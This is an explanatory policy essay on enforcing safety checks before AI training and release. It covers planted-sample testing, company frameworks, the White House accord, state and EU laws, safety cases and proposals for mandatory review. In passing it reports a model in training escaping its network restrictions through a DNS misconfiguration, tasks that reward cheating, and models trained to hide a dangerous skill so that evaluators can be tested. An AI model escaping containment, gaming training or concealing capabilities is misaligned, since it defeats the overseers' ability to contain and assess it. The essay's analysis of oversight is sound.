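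Narrow rules therefore work best as limits on damage, supplemented by tests that require judgement. These rules will also block some legitimate actions. If an agent may not delete more than 100 customer records at once, it can't do the annual clean-up, and an employee has to spend an afternoon on it. That is a minor inconvenience if the rule also prevents the agent from wiping the database.

### Measuring whether the check still works

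An organisation can measure how much a check catches by planting samples it knows are bad. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. Planted samples may also keep people alert, because they make bad samples less rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, people searching images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

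The invented developer could plant 50 dangerous code changes among the ones its engineers review. If the engineers catch 40, their true catch rate is probably between 66% and 90%. Measuring the catch rate of the full evaluation is harder, because each planted sample is a whole model and takes days to test. An outside laboratory could secretly train five models to have a dangerous skill and hide it. Even if the evaluators caught all five, their true catch rate could be as low as 55%, which would produce that result about one time in twenty. The serving machines must also be set to refuse files with the planted models' fingerprints, in case the evaluators approve one.

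Random re-checks after approval make careless approval risky for the reviewer. If a second team re-checks one in ten approved changes at random, a reviewer who approves 20 changes without properly examining them has about an 88% chance of having at least one re-checked. The second team shouldn't see the first result until it has finished its own check.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose re-checking the people as well as the work. An independent auditor would pick a piece of AI research and ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could, and a team that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything. The auditor wouldn't expect a team to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers often can't. Bodkin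 and colleagues found no published safety regime for leading AI developers that requires such proof of understanding, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

Hiding and changing the tests makes it harder for companies to prepare for them without making their products safer. A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it might depart from the published test sequence and test any car under ordinary driving conditions. Evaluators of AI models could write new questions for each model and mix tests into what looks like normal use. Secrecy prevents outsiders from criticising bad tests, but evaluators can publish the questions once they stop using them.

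Somebody independent of the developer should run these measurements and also assign and pay the evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The results should also have consequences. If the catch rate falls below an agreed level, the serving machines could stop accepting new attestations from that team until it passes another round of planted samples.

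## Judging the checks that AI developers and AI laws now require

The invented developer now has an evaluation that its machines enforce, that no one person can waive, and that independent people test. Six questions show how close a real requirement comes to this:

1. Can the developer go ahead without the check?
2. Which routes does the check cover, and do they include training and internal use?
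3. Does approval apply only to the exact version that customers use?
4. Who can waive the check?
5. What happens if the check fails or is late?
6. Who tests whether people can bypass it?

### Company policies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

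OpenAI's leadership can waive this check, although it looks like a hard stop and a product manager can't waive it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a team of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and then the company's leadership decides.

AiNews highlighted a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One argument for the clause is that holding a model back protects the public less when people can get a similar one elsewhere. But in the two-firm game, the clause lets one firm skip the check once the other has skipped it.

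The levels also require less than their names suggest. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, points out that a High ability to speed up AI research triggers only tighter security, whereas a High ability to help with biological or chemical weapons also triggers safeguards against misuse if the model is released publicly. The framework had not yet specified its responses to the Critical level.

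Those responses soon mattered, because in August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced preliminary evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It promised stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards, so the new rules may well be stricter. But OpenAI was free to rewrite the existing rules just as they began to affect a major product.

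OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing the model, with restrictions on its most powerful cyber abilities. The framework led to limits on the release but didn't prevent it, and no law required anyone outside the company to agree that the limits were enough.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version relies on roadmaps of planned safety work and on Risk Reports about the company's models. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, so an alarming report may require it to explain itself but not to stop. *All the lab's AI safety plans* reports that, under the 2025 policy, high-risk cases went to the board and to the trust that can elect most of the board's members.

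Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, the company reviews the safety argument before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels. It does the same before large-scale internal use of a model that could greatly speed up AI research. Google's internal councils approve the response.

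### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 adds joint promises by the companies. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team will confirm that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will also assess whether it does, and an independent board committee will oversee the work.

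The accord creates no legal duty, penalty, supervising agency or certificate, as Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that the companies and the government set on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. The auditors may therefore start work before the companies have settled what the auditors should check.

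| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the developer go ahead without the check?** | Yes, if its leaders decide to | Yes, if its leaders decide to | Yes, if its leaders decide to | Yes |
| **Routes covered** | Release at High; development too at Critical | Release and internal use | Release and some internal use | Training and deployment |
| **Exact version?** | No, but major changes need a new review | No, reports assess models more broadly | No, but the company repeats its tests | Not specified |
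| **Who can waive it?** | Company leaders | Company leaders | Company leaders | Each company |
| **If it fails or is late** | Leaders decide whether to wait | Leaders decide whether to wait | Internal councils decide what to do | The board committee should see that someone fixes the problem |
| **Who tests for bypass?** | Staff and invited outsiders test containment | Outside evaluators, promised in September 2026 | No outside tester required | An outside auditor, promised by the end of 2026 |

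The companies may also use software that blocks an unapproved launch, but their leaders control that software. The accord's best feature is the outside auditor, who is supposed to examine whether the controls work. An auditor could learn a great deal by trying to load an unapproved model by every known route, but one who only read the company's description of its controls would probably miss the kind of gap that Knight Capital's staff missed.

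### Publishing, being audited and waiting for permission

A law can require a developer to publish information about its safety work, to let an auditor examine that work, or to wait for permission before launching. These duties are easy to confuse because all of them may involve the same evaluation, but only a duty to wait makes the launch depend on the result.

| Law | Publish? | Be audited? | Wait for permission? |
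|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes | No |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813, as introduced | No | They concern who may audit or certify | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Partly | The Commission can evaluate a model | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Most must be in a register | By an outside body in some cases | A certificate in those cases; otherwise the provider's own declaration |

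California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most heavily to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report by the time they release each new frontier model. They must also give California summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

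This turns company policy into a legal duty, which is an improvement. A developer that has published a promise to run a ten-day evaluation breaks the law by skipping it. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could apparently drop the evaluation and launch a model before publishing either.

The fine is also small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and delay costs the hypothetical developer $3 million a day, so the maximum fine equals the cost of eight hours' delay. Even if the state were certain to catch the developer, it would have to find 30 violations for the fines to match the $30 million saved by skipping the evaluation.

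New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mostly follows California's approach. It requires faster incident reporting than California does and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, which is still only what a day's delay would cost the invented developer. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final act relies on disclosure.

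Illinois also requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). An audit can reveal that a company skipped its evaluation, but perhaps only after the launch. Crowell & Moring also report that California enacted laws in autumn 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors. Two California bills from 2025 show what this can involve. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to register with the state. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, giving those developers some protection in court. Better auditors would make a required check more meaningful, but neither bill would have required developers to wait for a check before launching.

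The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but the European Commission can evaluate it, ask them to restrict or withdraw it, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million. Even a 10% chance of that fine has an expected cost of $30 million, as much as the invented developer saves by skipping the check. A fine this large could change the developer's decision if the Commission were willing to impose it.

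Internal use of models is a weak point of the required checks in both the EU and California. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with both laws, covers models released to the public. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond what the law requires, so some of the company's safeguards still depend on its own policy.

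The EU act comes much closer to a compulsory check before release in its rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants and AI inside medical devices. A provider must complete an assessment before selling the system and repeat it after any substantial modification. Importers and distributors must confirm that the system has the required paperwork and marking before they sell it.

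For most of the listed uses, however, the provider carries out its own assessment. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has also postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

| | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
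| **Can the developer go ahead without the check?** | Not lawfully for the most capable models, but it needs no permit | Not lawfully, once the duties apply | Yes, unless its own published framework forbids it |
| **Routes covered** | Models on the EU market; internal use only partly | Sale and the provider's own use, for listed purposes and products | Release, with some reporting on internal use |
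| **Exact version?** | No, but developers must keep their assessments current | A substantial modification needs a new assessment | A substantially modified model needs a new report |
| **Who can waive it?** | The developer judges its own tests | A national authority, temporarily, for reasons such as public safety | The developer, by changing its framework |
| **If it fails or is late** | Possible fine or restriction | The system may not go on sale | Possible fine |
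| **Who tests for bypass?** | The Commission can investigate | Market authorities, mostly after sale | State officials can investigate, and employees can report problems |

Under all of these laws, a company can still technically serve a general-purpose model without an approved evaluation. The laws rely on companies obeying, or on officials catching those that don't.

### A safety case before training

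A check at launch comes too late if a model breaks out during training. On 28 September 2026, during its 11-day pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards good results.

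OpenAI would ideally want this document to be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model can't harm anyone outside the company. That might rest on three supporting claims, each of which would need evidence: the model's environment has no internet access, testers have failed to break out of it, and staff can stop the run in time.

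OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the company's more practical initial guidelines include removing training tasks that reward cheating, attacking the test environments with partly trained versions of the model, and keeping records that agents can't alter. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later internal or public use.

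OpenAI's proposed approval process is stronger than a single manager's signature, but how much stronger depends on whether the reviewers decide independently. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run. If three reviewers each had a 20% chance of giving way to pressure, and decided independently, all three would give way only 0.8% of the time. But they all work for OpenAI, and if they all follow a chief executive who has a 20% chance of deciding to go ahead anyway, the chance that all three give way is still 20%.

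Under the guidelines, a run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. Failing closed is a good choice here, because the company knows least about what the model is doing when nobody is attending to an alert.

A safety case can still rest on a false claim. In the escape of 20 September, a model in training got around its network restrictions by using a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. A safety case written the day before might well have stated that the model could not reach the internet. To support such a claim, staff need to keep trying to reach the internet from inside the environment, because a wrong setting won't show up on a network diagram.

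By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for research, internal deployment and public release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI was introducing safety cases throughout training, accepting that this would slow releases, and had built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't rely on each research team to build its own off switch.

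The Control Room is well placed, but the model keeps running until someone or something stops it. Software can also do a lot in 35 seconds. In that time, the faulty trading program in the SEC's example would have sent 35,000 orders worth $210 million. To make training depend on the safety case, OpenAI would need the software that assigns work to its machines to block any run without a valid one.

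### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

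Evaluators who are present all year could avoid some of the problems of a one-week test. They could follow a model from training to release and notice if the final version differed from the one they had tested. How much they notice depends on their access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors have access to a model's internals and training process, staff for interviews, and records of management decisions and of how the company allocates its computing power. The computing records would be especially useful for finding bypasses, since an unexplained block of machine time may be an undeclared run.

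Access alone doesn't let an evaluator stop training or a launch. By the time METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems in October, the company had already resumed training. An embedded evaluator who finds a problem can warn managers and perhaps the public. To hold up a launch, the evaluator needs a contractual veto or, better, one of the keys that the serving machines require.

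Working inside a company may also make evaluators more sympathetic to it. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for lenient auditors, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US body that inspects the firms auditing public companies.

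### Proposals for a binding check before release

Some AI companies now ask for stronger laws. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that systems must pass before deployment. A company might sincerely want this, since both firms in the two-firm game earn more when both have to test. A large company might also hope the rules would burden smaller competitors.

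In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that frontier models should have to pass a review before public release. He would limit how long each decision lasts and give operators of critical infrastructure early access so that they could prepare their defences. He considers two possible reviewers, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and government-licensed private companies called independent verification organisations.

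The US government can already stop a model without such a process. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, which effectively suspended access worldwide. According to Sexton, the order followed another company's report of a way around the model's safeguards, not a systematic evaluation. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. It had no agreed test for using this power, and Sexton's main complaint is that nobody could predict when it would do so again.

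In October 2026, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would give private verifiers a role. As Sexton describes it, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But neither this bill nor the related draft Great American AI Act requires anybody to decide, before release, whether to block the model. A developer could release a model while the verifier was still examining it, and the model could answer many dangerous questions during the 72 hours the verifier has to report a risk.

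Private verifiers would make it harder for a president to favour or punish a particular company, although the FRONTIER Act leaves the final power with the Secretary. They would also have a conflict of interest, because the developers pay them. Assigning and paying verifiers as in the Gujarat experiment should reduce this conflict.

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels that could be used to set the depth of a required audit. They recommend the lowest level, roughly the best current practice, for all frontier AI. They say the most advanced companies should soon reach the second, where auditors rely less on the company's own statements and examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of AI. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so a law that required them now would either stop every release or lead officials to accept weaker audits under the same name.

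The most serious objection to compulsory review is that the tests may not be good enough to decide anything. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on a choice about scoring. Sexton himself accepts that calling a model safe is an assessment, not a scientific fact. The EU's delay is also a warning, since the technical standards for its high-risk assessments weren't ready in time. But a law can begin with conditions that are easier to verify. It could require independent evaluators to test the exact model being launched, with enough time and access, and require the developer to fix any serious escape route they find. Those conditions wouldn't prove that the model was safe, but they would prevent a launch without a proper test.

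CAISI couldn't do this work with its present budget of $15 million a year, which is what five days of delay cost the invented developer. Sexton wants at least $100 million. Staff may be harder to find than money. Suppose six companies each submit ten models a year and each review takes one team ten working days, for a total of 600 days. A team works about 230 days a year, so three teams would be busy 87% of the time, and some models would have to wait if several were submitted in the same month.

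A ten-day check takes longer if there is a queue, and developers fear delays like those in US drug regulation, where approval can take years. A deadline would help, but lawmakers would then have to decide what happens when the reviewer misses it. If the model is released automatically, the developer has a reason to hand over information slowly, but if the model has to wait, the agency can block it by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise would be to count the time only from when the submission is complete. If the agency was late, the developer could release the model to a limited group of customers while a court or a senior official demanded a decision.

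Compulsory review could also entrench large firms. A $5 million review would cost a company with $10 billion in sales 0.05% of its revenue, and a company with $50 million in sales 10%. California avoids most of this problem by placing its heaviest duties on large developers, but a small company can also make a dangerous model. A threshold based on what a model can do would be safer than one based on revenue, and a public fund could pay for small companies' reviews.

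Foreign rivals are harder to deal with. Sexton's rule would apply to every company that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, so a foreign developer couldn't lawfully undercut American ones there by skipping the review. It could still sell elsewhere, publish its model's weights or supply its own government. American developers would lose some business and perhaps some of their lead, and they would lose far more if the review took a year than if it took ten days. This is a strong reason to keep the review short but a much weaker one to have none, because an American model can harm Americans whatever foreign developers do.

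Developers could also agree on limits among themselves. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted developers to show that their safeguards worked before passing each of a series of capability limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI had not decided where the limit should be or how a developer would pass. Such private agreements carry a legal risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development. If a law required the same check of every developer, they would have less to agree on privately.
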